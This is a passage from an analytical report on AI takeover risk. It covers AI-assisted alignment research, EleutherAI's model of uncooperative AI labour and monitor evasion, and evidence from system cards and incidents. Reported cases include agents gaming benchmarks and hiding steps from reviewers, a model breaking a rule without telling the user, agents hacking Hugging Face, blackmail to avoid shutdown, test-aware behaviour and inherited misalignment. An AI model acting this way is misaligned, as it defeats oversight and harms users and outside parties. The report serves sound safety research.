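If each AI helps assess the next, the first must be checked some other way. *P(doom|AGI) is high* objects that plans for AI systems to do alignment research assume a sufficiently aligned AI at the start, and questions how this avoids "an infinite, error-prone, regress". Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that the plan they describe requires the first AI, Agent 0, not to be scheming. A mistake about Agent 0 would spread, because a scheming Agent 0 would help write the assessment of Agent 1.

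The regress stops at the humans who check the first assistant, so the question is whether they can check it well enough. Carlsmith thinks their job is easier than people often suppose, because the first assistants only need to match top human researchers. He compares it to a detective listening to Bob's alibi. If Bob tells a long and consistent story, the detective may reasonably believe him, partly because few people could invent one, but the same story would prove very little if it came from a superintelligence.

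Carlsmith also thinks that people might build an AI that can do conceptual alignment research without first doing much of it themselves, just as they might build one that can do physics without first doing much physics. But he concedes that someone must combine many kinds of evidence to judge whether the first assistant is safe. This is one of the tasks on which Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors. Carlsmith hopes that humans can do it for the first assistant without much AI help.

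### Starting with work that people can check

In Carlsmith's order of work, assistants begin with research that people can test, so people need to trust the first assistants less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried something similar in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and they cite the warning from Bowkis and colleagues as one reason for choosing problems with existing benchmarks.

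Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each problem at once. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, run it for about half an hour on a single chip and receive a score on several benchmarks. It had to write up the method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't adjust its reasons to fit them. The researchers also hid one benchmark per problem from the agents. On all ten problems, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

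The hidden benchmark matters because an agent can raise a score without fixing the underlying problem. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Researchers could discover this for these ten problems by running another test, but they may not have another test they trust for a system more capable than any they have studied.

Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 runs for cheating by the agents and excluded 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some concealed a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Chen and colleagues detected.

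This is good evidence that current agents can do useful alignment research when humans have already chosen the test. It is much weaker evidence that agents can choose the tests themselves, or judge what a good score means for a much more powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues worry about agents taking over these decisions. Once agents design the tests as well as the methods, a flaw in one test will affect all the research that relies on it.

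Even formal proof may not settle everything. *P(doom|AGI) is high* mentions the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal to run a superintelligent AI's plans through a proof checker, and raises the concern that the AI could physically interfere with the checker's output. That concern is much weaker for a human-level assistant, which is another reason to start early.

### Independent assistants and the option to stop

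Researchers could also have different assistants check one another's work. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the reviewer that read the agents' code ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have shared some of their blind spots. Assistants from different developers, trained on different data, should share fewer.

How much this helps depends on how many blind spots the reviewers still share. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. If half of the errors each one misses are invisible to all of them, the figure is just over 10%, and adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring it below 10%. Assistants from rival companies may still have learned from much of the same text and from human judges with similar biases. Human reviewers think differently from AI assistants,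 but Bowkis and colleagues note that they share biases as well.

Both safeguards accomplish little if developers deploy the system regardless of what the checks find. Carlsmith says that developers who realize they are about to rely on scheming assistants should first look for another plan, such as holding back more capable AI.

An option to stop is less useful after an undetected error, because nothing looks wrong. Developers could require strong evidence of safety before they deploy, instead of waiting for evidence of danger, but they would then hold back some aligned systems too. Suppose this stricter standard stops a third of the misaligned systems that researchers with assistants would otherwise have deployed, and a tenth of the aligned ones. Misaligned deployments fall from 45% to 30%, and the risk falls from 13.5% to 9.0%, which is lower than the 10.5% for researchers working alone.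 But developers now hold systems back in almost 30% of these futures instead of 10%, so the improvement lasts only if they, and everyone else who could build such a system, are prepared to wait.

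## Modelling assistance as continuous feedback

The basic formula assumes that assistants either arrive in time or don't, and that researchers then succeed or fail once. But AI systems already help build and test their successors, so how well one generation turns out affects the next.

The invented example can include this feedback. Suppose that the futures with assistants have ten successive generations of AI, and only the tenth can take control. The 60% success rate with assistants is now the chance that the first generation is aligned, and whether each later generation is aligned depends on the one before it.

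| Chance a generation is aligned if the last one was | Chance if the last one was not | Risk if the first has a 30% chance | Risk at 60% | Risk at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 15.3% | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| 95% | 20% | 13.3% | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 0% | 24.9% | 22.8% | 20.7% |

If an aligned generation always produces an aligned successor and a misaligned one never does, the result is the same as in the basic formula, and the final generation is aligned only if the first one is. The first generation matters much less if alignment can be lost and regained. Suppose an aligned generation has a 90% chance of producing an aligned successor, and a misaligned one has a 20% chance. Tripling the odds that the first generation is aligned then lowers the risk by only about half a percentage point, because its effect has almost disappeared ten generations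 later. Raising the 90% to 95% lowers the risk by about two percentage points.

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), written mainly by David Johnston for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, replaces the separate generations with continuous change. In its model, part of the work AI systems do on building new AI is cooperative and part is not, so no generation is wholly aligned or misaligned. The model tracks how the cooperative and uncooperative shares change as AI does more of the work.

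### What flows between the two kinds of work

EleutherAI defines uncooperative work as behaviour that a sufficiently mature later audit would flag as undesirable and that tends to make successor systems behave the same way. It is measured by task, so a model that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% uncooperative work.

People and cooperative AI systems sometimes accidentally build a system that behaves badly, because they overlooked something or didn't understand the training well enough. EleutherAI calls this leakage. It runs in one direction only, since carelessness may make the next model less cooperative but is unlikely to make it more so. Uncooperative work also leads to more uncooperative work, for example when a new model inherits habits from the systems that helped train it.

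Detection and repair counteract both. People and cooperative AI systems document misbehaviour and then fix some of it, while uncooperative work makes misbehaviour harder to see. AI also becomes harder to monitor because there is more of it doing more complicated things.

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar. One unit of time is how long AI labour takes to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or roughly seven months if it doubles every five months. A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore follow the same path at different speeds. Human labour stays constant, so it shrinks relative to AI labour over time.

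### One step of the calculation

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value today |
|---|---|---|
| q_u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 0.05 |
| q_c | Cooperative share, 1 − q_u | 0.95 |
| q_h | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5 |
| k_cu, k_hu | Leakage rates for cooperative AI and for humans | 0.062 each |
| k_uu | How well uncooperative work reproduces itself, compared with cooperative work | 1 |
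| O_fix | Share of misbehaviour that people have both found and fixed | 0.28 |
| δ | Part of the intercepted work that is lost, with the rest becoming cooperative | 0.7 |
| γ | Speed at which new systems change the mix (1 if old systems are never replaced) | 1.75 |

Four lines update the uncooperative share:

```
G    = k_cu × q_c + k_hu × q_h + k_uu × q_u
F_u  = (1 − O_fix) × G
F    = q_c + q_h + k_uu × q_u − δ × O_fix × G
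q_u' = γ × (F_u / F − q_u)
```

G is the new uncooperative work before correction, F_u is what remains of it after correction, and F is all new work of both kinds. In the last line, the uncooperative share moves towards F_u/F, the uncooperative share of new work. The speed of AI progress doesn't appear because it multiplies F_u and F equally and so cancels in that ratio.

With today's values, cooperative AI leaks 0.062 × 0.95 = 0.059, humans leak 0.062 × 5 = 0.310, and uncooperative work reproduces 0.05 of itself. These add up to 0.419, of which 72% escapes correction, leaving 0.302. Total new work is 6 − 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.419 = 5.918. The uncooperative share of it is 0.05097, so

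q_u' = 1.75 × (0.05097 − 0.05) = 0.0017

The share rises by less than 0.2 percentage points per unit of the clock. The rise is small because EleutherAI chose the leakage rate to hold today's share roughly steady. But the result changes a great deal if human labour shrinks and everything else stays the same.

| Human labour relative to AI labour | Part of new uncooperative work that comes from earlier uncooperative work | Rise in the uncooperative share per unit of the clock |
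|---|---|---|
| 5 times (today) | 12% | 0.2 points |
| Equal | 29% | 2.2 points |
| Negligible | 46% | 5.3 points |

Humans and cooperative AI leak at the same rate in this model, so greater carelessness by AI doesn't explain the rise. Humans contribute leakage but no uncooperative work that reproduces itself. While they do most of the work, they dilute what the AI systems pass on.

### The contest between detection and evasion

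The worked step held O_fix at 0.28, but in the full model O_fix changes too. It depends on three stocks, each measured relative to total AI labour: misbehaviour that people have documented but not fixed (b), misbehaviour they have fixed (s), and everything that keeps misbehaviour hidden (e).

```
b' = F_m / F − ρ × b − b
s' = ρ × b − s
e' = F_e / F − e

O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + e)
O_fix = s / (b + s + e)
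```

The repair rate ρ is how quickly documented misbehaviour gets fixed. The final term in each of the first three lines reflects dilution, since the same amount of monitoring covers a smaller share of AI labour as that labour grows.

F_m and F_e are the new detection and the new evasion:

```
F_m = c_m × (q_c + q_h / a_AI/H)
F_e = c_0 × F + a_E/M × c_m × q_u
```

Cooperative AI and humans produce detection at a rate c_m, and a_AI/H is the effectiveness of AI at this work relative to humans. The c_0 term represents the difficulty that growth itself adds. The other term represents evasion by uncooperative systems, where a_E/M is the effectiveness of evasion relative to detection. EleutherAI gives evasion a twofold advantage because it thinks uncooperative systems have more to lose from a single failure and would put in more effort.

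At the central values, monitoring detects half of all misbehaviour and people have fixed 56% of what it detects, so 28% of all misbehaviour has been fixed. If that 28% stayed constant, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16% once human labour became negligible. In the full model it settles near 25%, because evasion reduces the proportion of misbehaviour that monitoring detects to about a third and the proportion fixed to about 19%. Evasion therefore accounts for roughly nine percentage points of the final share.

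### Where the numbers come from

The starting share of 5% is based on two different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's monitors flagged deception in 4.8% of the use of its o3 model and 1.6% for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking. In Google DeepMind's audits, Gemini models sabotaged about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, though the rate fell to fractions of a percent when the scenarios were more natural. EleutherAI chose an observed rate of 2.5% and doubled it, assuming that monitoring detects half of cases.

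That half is also a judgment. In controlled tests, monitors caught about 30% to 90% of agents' hidden side tasks, depending on what the monitors had access to. The closest real-world comparison is computer security, where for a decade organisations have discovered about 43% of their breaches themselves.

The repair rate comes from five sets of published results for Anthropic's models. On a fixed test, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour fell halfway to the lowest possible score in about four months. Dividing the five-month doubling time of AI labour by this half-life gives a ρ of about 1.27.

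The model's results depend more on takeoff speed than they first appear to, because takeoff speed cancels out only if repair speeds up along with everything else. If AI labour doubled every three months and repairs still had a half-life of four months, ρ would fall to 0.75, which is low enough in the model for uncooperative work to take over completely.

The input δ, the part of the intercepted work that is lost, has the least evidence behind it, but EleutherAI found that changing it made little difference to the results. The self-reproduction rate matters much more, and only broad theoretical arguments support its value. EleutherAI sets it at 1, which favours neither kind of work, partly because new training methods inherit a lot from old ones whether the old ones were good or bad. It also cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that each side can copy any strategy the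 other uses to gain influence. A disadvantage of 30% would change the outcome, and no measurement rules out a disadvantage of that size.

### The central path and the sampled ones

At the central values, AI labour equals human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later, when AI labour is about ten times human labour, and then rises slowly towards 25%. It does not pass 20% until more than five years after the two kinds of labour were equal.

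EleutherAI treats any path above 10% as high-risk but calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. It also says the model is less informative above the threshold, where uncooperative systems might start to undermine cooperative ones directly. The 25% figure therefore means little more than that the path crosses the threshold and stays above it.

EleutherAI tested how much the result depends on the inputs by running the model many times with seven inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. In 35% of runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. Among the runs that ended above 20%, a quarter reached 20% within about five months of AI labour matching human labour, and the slowest quarter took more than three years.

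Changing one input at a time shows what it would take to bring the central path back below 10%.

| Input | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | Fall by about half |
| Self-reproduction of uncooperative work | Fall by about 30% |
| Monitoring | Become about 3 times as effective |
| Repair of documented misbehaviour | Become about 6 times as fast |

Repair alone can't push the share much below 8%, however fast it becomes, because people can fix only the problems they have observed. Better human work doesn't prevent the bad outcome on the central path. Starting with less uncooperative AI or reducing human leakage changes the early years, but the share ends up at the same level, much as the first generation's influence wears off in the invented example.

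The random runs are more pessimistic than this table in one respect, because they draw the self-reproduction rate from between 0.85 and 1.35 and so never include the 30% disadvantage that would rescue the central path. EleutherAI describes such a disadvantage as within its range of uncertainty. A range wide enough to include it would probably have raised the 35%.

EleutherAI concludes, with many caveats, that safety investment should roughly triple. This assumes that monitoring grows in proportion to investment. Elsewhere, EleutherAI finds it plausible that research output grows only with the square root of investment, in which case tripling output would take nine times the investment.

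### No single handoff

In the model, AI takes over the work gradually, and nothing special happens at the handoff that many plans for using AI assistants aim to reach in good condition. The share of the work that is uncooperative depends on leakage, reproduction and repair long before and long after AI starts doing most of the work.

This is partly an assumption, since EleutherAI acknowledges that smooth equations with constant rates produce smooth paths and that a sudden jump in leakage would produce a sudden failure. The model therefore isn't evidence that a real handoff would be gradual. It does show that a successful handoff isn't enough if alignment keeps leaking afterwards, and that later repair can make up for a poor start if uncooperative work hasn't already come to dominate.

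The scenario *AI 2027*, about a race to build superintelligence, contains such a jump: an AI system that is not opposed to its developers helps to build one that is. EleutherAI represents this by raising the leakage rate to 0.9. Detection and repair would then both have to improve about 30-fold to keep the uncooperative share to just over 10%, compared with the three- to sixfold improvements that prevent a bad outcome on the central path.

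The jump would at least be visible, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding, so the observed rate of misbehaviour rises before monitoring gets worse. A slow rise to the same level may not produce a visible increase in misbehaviour.

### Checking the model against what people can observe

People can't see the true uncooperative share, only the rate of misbehaviour their monitors report. In the random runs, this reported rate is somewhat informative. When AI labour equals human labour, 60% of the runs with a reported rate no higher than today's stay below the 10% line in the long run, compared with 29% of the others. When AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79% and 22%. Even so, every good path has a bad one whose reported rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely, so a low reported rate can't guarantee safety.

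EleutherAI finds support for one of the model's predictions, that newer audits should detect more misbehaviour in the same models. Anthropic has tested some models repeatedly with newer versions of its audits, and the scores for misaligned behaviour tend to rise even though the models haven't changed.

This supports the idea that earlier audits missed things, but it only weakly supports the model as a whole. The data already existed, and almost anyone who expects tests to improve would predict the same result. Anthropic also changed the AI judges along with the audits, so stricter judges could explain some of the rise. A more demanding prediction is that scores for an old AI model will eventually level off when the audit covers only the kinds of work that model did. If the scores did level off, researchers could estimate how much misbehaviour the original audit had missed.

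The model also predicts that, without more safety effort, observed misbehaviour will start to rise faster as AI takes over development. If this is right, researchers should also find misbehaviour passing from one AI system to another.

There are early signs that this can happen. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack passed information to later generations of agents. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that later agents acted on an inherited goal in 58% of test runs, or 18% with a weaker prompt. The researchers had deliberately made the first agents misaligned, so neither figure measures how often this would happen without that intervention.

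Traits can also pass between models through training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines cases in which a model picks up a trait, such as a favourite colour, from another model's seemingly unrelated output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) questions how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, one method of fine-tuning models. Neither paper gives a value for the self-reproduction rate, which depends on every route by which behaviour spreads in real use.

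### What the constant rates leave out

The model's most consequential simplification is to treat all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become truer. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%. The central path is therefore better understood as a projection of what happens if misbehaviour becomes able to spread than as an extrapolation from present conditions.

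The assumption that leakage is constant may be wrong. Leakage could rise if more capable systems pursue broader goals that conflict more often with their developers' wishes, or fall if AI developers turn out to be more careful than human ones.

The self-reproduction rate is unlikely to stay constant either. If some kinds of uncooperative behaviour spread better than others, those kinds will make up a growing share of the total and the average rate will rise. The rate may also fluctuate as new ways of spreading appear and people block them. When EleutherAI let both leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate, the share of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and kind of the fluctuations.

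The repair rate is hard to measure because a falling audit score may mean that developers removed a bad behaviour, or only that the model stopped showing it in that audit. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) examines a selection process that could cause the second outcome, in which models spread according to their scores on alignment tests instead of their real value. If some repairs only hide misbehaviour, O_fix is lower than 28% and the central path is too optimistic.

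*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disagrees more fundamentally about using AI to check AI. It also treats alignment as a quantity that safety work builds up, but in its model alignment decays as agents become able to do more than people can verify, and using AI as the verifier speeds up the decay. In EleutherAI's model, cooperative AI improves monitoring. Which model is right depends on whether AI checkers stay reliable on work that people can't judge. Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues on the same question.

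People's behaviour is also constant in the model, so they don't respond to a rising rate of misbehaviour by slowing down or moving staff to safety work, although EleutherAI recommends that they prepare to do so. Such a response could keep many of the bad paths below 10%. But the model also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms, and in reality a large response to a false alarm could waste a lot of good work.

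*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a human response that can change. In this model, AI systems give up some of their own growth when they help people. Helping can still benefit them, because related systems may all fail at once, and people may choose to restore the ones that helped. Helpfulness then works like insurance, and it can spread without any AI intending to cooperate.

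The insurance has value only if people can tell which systems helped them and the systems can't easily recover on their own. But AI systems may learn to restore themselves, and people may stop checking which systems helped, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment established through restrictions can erode after the restrictions end, unless people continue to reward it. In EleutherAI's terms, the relative reproduction of uncooperative work would depend on what people do, and could rise as AI depends less on them.

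### Why 25% is not a probability of catastrophe

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated introduction to the model, presents the model as an alternative to unproductive arguments over the overall probability of AI takeover. The model's 25% figure refers to the share of AI development work that is uncooperative. A world with that share could be heading for disaster, or it could be wasteful and badly run but still under human control. The model doesn't include AI takeover as an event or estimate how likely it is at a given share of uncooperative work.

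The random runs don't give a probability of catastrophe either. Although 65% of them end above the 10% line, that proportion depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose for the inputs, and crossing the line isn't a catastrophe.

Someone who accepted the 65% would still need a figure like h, the chance that failure ends in catastrophe, to estimate the risk. If a quarter of the high-risk paths led to a takeover and none of the others did, the risk would be about 16%, close to the figure in the invented example. If half of them did, it would be about 33%. Both fractions are invented, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

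## How likely intent alignment is by default

The basic formula starts with D, the chance that advanced AI turns out intent-aligned without a breakthrough. Published estimates of D, or of something close to it, range from about zero to 70%. People disagree about what AI training does, and they also mean different things by "default".

### Three meanings of "default"

"By default" can mean that developers train AI to be useful, with no special effort to align it, and it happens to try to do what they want. It can also mean that they apply today's alignment techniques to much more capable systems. One of the main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Or it can mean that large teams work hard to improve such techniques without discovering anything fundamentally new. D in the invented example includes ordinary safety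 work, so it is closest to this last meaning.

The 2025 essay that estimated a 2.6% risk from a chain of five safeguards assumes roughly current methods. A more optimistic essay from late 2025 argues that intent alignment is already happening, but gives no number. One of its readers replied with an estimate of about 40%, taking "default" to mean hundreds of very smart people working day and night on existing kinds of techniques.

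| Source | Date | Estimate | What it is the chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as the 2025 essay reads them | 2025 | About 0% | Current methods avoid catastrophic misalignment |
| The 2025 essay itself | 2025 | 70% | The same |
| Reader of the optimistic essay | Late 2025 | 40%, or perhaps 55% if Anthropic builds the AI | Hundreds of people working hard on existing techniques succeed |
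| Carlsmith | 2021 | 60% | Systems that don't seek power are not much harder to build than attractive ones that do |
| Superforecasters | May 2023 | 42% | The same as Carlsmith |

The last two figures are the chances that Carlsmith's third premise is false. They include whatever research achieves by 2070, so they are closer to the chance that somebody solves alignment at all. The reader also disagrees with the essay by more than the gap between 40% and 70%, since hundreds of people improving today's methods should do at least as well as the methods alone.

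Mixing definitions of D can distort the risk estimate even when a person's beliefs are consistent. Suppose today's techniques would be enough in 200 of the example's 1,000 futures, and hard work on them would be enough in another 200. D is 0.2 on the narrower definition and 0.4 on the broader one. With the broader definition, researchers still solve alignment in 46% of the other 600 futures, or 276. With the narrower one, the 200 futures that need hard work also count as solved by researchers, which makes 476 of 800, or 59.5%. Both versions leave 324 failures and a risk of 16.2%. But combining the narrow D with the 46% gives 21.6%, and combining the broad D with the 59.5% gives about 12%.

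On the broader definition, D also depends on how much work remains. An essay from early 2026 compares AI safety with older engineering problems, using rough estimates that its author mostly got from language models. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. The author guesses that the field is 10–20% done and probably won't finish before superintelligence arrives. The 10–20% figure is a personal judgment, with less basis in measurement than the person-year estimates.

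### The case for optimism

Alignment researchers have long worried that harder training would teach AI systems to chase the training score in ways nobody wanted. The optimistic essay's author thinks models have instead become better at following developers' intentions as they have become more capable. The author finds models' written reasoning mostly honest and free of plans to take over, and doubts that current models could hide such plans there unless someone trained them to.

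Some of the worst behaviour in tests may come from models misreading what people want. In a test by Apollo Research, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade and concealed it. The optimistic author points out that its simulated colleagues had practically invited it to do so. The rate of this behaviour fell to almost 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they encouraged it. The 2025 essay makes a similar point about tests in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. It cites Google DeepMind work that attributed this to confusion and found that models stopped resisting shutdown when asked not to.

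Models don't always follow clear instructions. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 impossible coding tasks, the model cheated 35% of the time, even with a prompt that asked it to report such tasks and not to write code just to pass the tests.

The 2025 essay also predicts that good behaviour will generalise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception. The essay argues in response that reinforcement learning has so far shaped AI behaviour much more closely than evolution shaped ours, and that developers can keep training models in new kinds of situations. Its author, like Clymer, hopes small errors will shrink as each model helps supervise the next.

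### Weak systems and watched systems

Pessimists discount the good behaviour of current systems for two reasons. These systems may be too weak to reveal what stronger ones would do, and they may behave well because they can tell that someone is testing them.

In an essay on controlling AI motivations, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Like Bowkis and colleagues, he thinks developers must use safe tests to predict what an AI would do with a real opportunity to cause harm, and they may not get a second attempt. The problem gets harder as AI becomes more capable, because it can do damage in more situations, which leaves fewer safe tests.

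We can still sometimes predict how someone will act in a situation they haven't faced. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity. But he lists several reasons AI is harder to judge. People may be unable to tell whether its behaviour is good, or to train the behaviour they want. They can't create some of the situations it will face, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. The AI may be working against their tests, and they understand little of how it reaches its decisions.

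A small experiment shows how training can teach the wrong lesson without anyone noticing. Researchers trained a neural network to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and always put the cheese near the top right corner. The network did well, but when they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner.

Something similar could happen with human values. The reader who gave the 40% estimate distinguishes an AI with arbitrary goals and good habits from one that really wants people to do well but has a slightly different idea of what that means. A superintelligence of the second kind might still kill everyone. The reader thinks that talking to current models and reading their reasoning provides good evidence against the first possibility, but much weaker evidence against the second.

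The optimistic author replied that an AI that cares about morality would look for a better version of it as it became more intelligent. The reader objected that an AI whose values differ from ours would have no reason to want them changed. It might accept correction if developers had trained it to, and the author conceded that the argument was better put this way. So the hope that errors will shrink depends on AI systems continuing to accept correction, which is a narrower property than having good values.

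A separate problem is that models may behave better when they know they are being tested. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that when Anthropic researchers suppressed that model's awareness of being tested, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly. Tests that a model recognises as tests will therefore make it look somewhat better aligned than it is.

### What Anthropic found in Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

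Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes one of the more detailed alignment assessments so far. Staff generated tens of thousands of test conversations, read hundreds of transcripts, and used AI to screen 15% of the transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. They also monitored the model's work inside the company and examined its internal activity.

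Opus 5 got better overall scores than any earlier Claude model on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which AI systems test a model in simulated situations. It was also less willing to help with misuse than any other model tested. Monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight.

It did find attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered. In one case, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to guess the password. In another, the model fetched a web page by a method its instructions had forbidden, after reasoning its way around the rule, and didn't tell the user. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks in these cases and had no goal of its own. That is reassuring about the risk of takeover, but an assistant that breaks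 an explicit rule without telling the user isn't fully intent-aligned.

The evidence on whether Opus 5 knew it was being tested is mixed. It mentioned the possibility less often than other recent models, and Anthropic doesn't know why. But researchers found cases in its internal activity where it seemed aware of a grader without saying so. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have changed the assessment's overall conclusions. It also had another of its models, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft honest but noted that it omitted how Opus 5 behaves when directing other AI agents.

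Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it has the best audit scores of any model the company has tested, and that it is much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it has been given or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reports that the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios and that the model improved on nearly every measure.

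Not all of Opus 5.5's safety results improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of coding and computer use without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the models compared. This matters for misuse but is weak evidence about D, since an intent-aligned model can still help a malicious user.

Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent ten business days before Opus 5.5's release testing the model's ability to speed up AI research, but did not assess its alignment (METR, 2026).

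### Incidents and a changed verdict

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

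In both cases, as in the Opus 5 violations, a system pursued a task beyond the limits people had set, though the break-in was on a much larger scale and harmed an outside company. Both cases count against the claim that current training reliably makes AI do what its developers intend, but neither is evidence of a long-term plan to take control.

Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk rose during the same period. In July it called the alignment risk from Opus 5 "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview, released earlier that year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was still "low", despite its record audit scores. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and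 Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the same estimate for a later model, but thinks such judgments rest on "vibes".

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that an earlier "very low" verdict was more confident than the evidence supported. It raises concerns about some of the measures, the model's awareness of tests, and the use of similar models as judges, but doesn't claim that the model was unsafe.

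Even a correct verdict of "low" can't be converted directly into an estimate of D, because it describes the danger from present models. A badly misaligned model may pose little danger if it isn't capable of much harm.

### How evidence should change D

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a probability after seeing new evidence. For evidence E,

P(D | E) = P(D) × P(E | D) / [P(D) × P(E | D) + (1 − P(D)) × P(E | not D)]

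The two conditional probabilities on the right are called likelihoods. They express how strongly someone would have expected the evidence if D were true and if D were false.

Suppose current models behave well in tests. In the invented example, good behaviour is 90% likely if advanced AI will be aligned by default and 60% likely if it won't be. Current models therefore behave well in 360 of the 400 futures with default alignment and 360 of the 600 without it. Default alignment holds in half of the futures that fit the evidence, so D rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

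Now suppose there is a serious incident, which is 50% likely if D holds and 80% likely if it doesn't, whether or not the models did well in tests. That leaves 180 futures with default alignment and 288 without it, so D falls to 180/468, or 0.38. If nothing else in the formula changes, the risk goes from 16.2% to 13.5% after the good tests and then to 16.6% after the incident. (Other things probably would change, since the same evidence bears on whether AI assistants are trustworthy.)

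Two people can start with the same probability for D, agree on everything that happened, and still end with very different probabilities because they assign different likelihoods. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways of reading the same evidence. Each starts with a probability of 0.4 for D and assumes that, if D holds, good behaviour has a 90% chance and an incident has a 50% chance.

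| What someone believes about failures of default alignment | Good behaviour if D is false | Incident if D is false | D after both | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example's values | 60% | 80% | 0.38 | 16.6% |
| Current models would already show them | 30% | 80% | 0.56 | 12.0% |
| They appear only in much stronger systems | 85% | 55% | 0.39 | 16.4% |
| Misaligned models behave well when watched | 85% | 80% | 0.31 | 18.7% |

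The two pessimistic arguments have different implications for how to weigh the evidence so far. If failures appear only in much stronger systems, current models provide little evidence either way, so a person who dismisses good test results for this reason should largely dismiss the incidents too. A pessimist who ignores every good result but counts every incident has to argue instead that misaligned models behave well when watched, which would make good results weak evidence but leave incidents as strong evidence.

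People may also disagree about how to interpret a model's behavior. In the discussion of the optimistic essay, one reader said a model had invented quotations when asked for some from a scanned document. The reader thought the model had tried to look good instead of admitting that it couldn't read the file. Others thought it was an ordinary mistake by a model that produces plausible text. If so, it is evidence more about ability than about intent, and it should be almost equally likely whether or not intent alignment happens by default.

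Repeated good results from similar audits deserve less weight than the first. If three good audits were independent, each with likelihoods of 90% and 60%, they would raise D from 0.40 to 0.69. But similar audits of related models can all be wrong for the same reason, like the ten papers that assumed the same theory. Anthropic's newer scenarios probably add more evidence than another run of the old ones.

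Incidents also need careful interpretation, because companies run enormous numbers of AI agents. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks if D holds and once in 10,000 if it doesn't. After 100,000 tasks, the chance of at least one incident is 63% in the first case and almost 100% in the second. After a million tasks it is almost 100% in both, so learning that an incident has happened should hardly change the probability of D. The number of incidents would still be informative, because we would expect about 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. To use that number, people need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and how many incidents went undetected.

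## How much assistance raises the chance of success

If alignment doesn't come by default, the risk depends partly on s1 and s0, the chances that researchers solve it in time with AI assistants and without them. Nobody can observe either number. Researchers can measure how much faster people work with AI, but working twice as fast doesn't double the chance of success. Extra speed changes the outcome only if alignment is too hard to solve in time without the assistants but easy enough to solve in time with them.

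### From research effort to a probability

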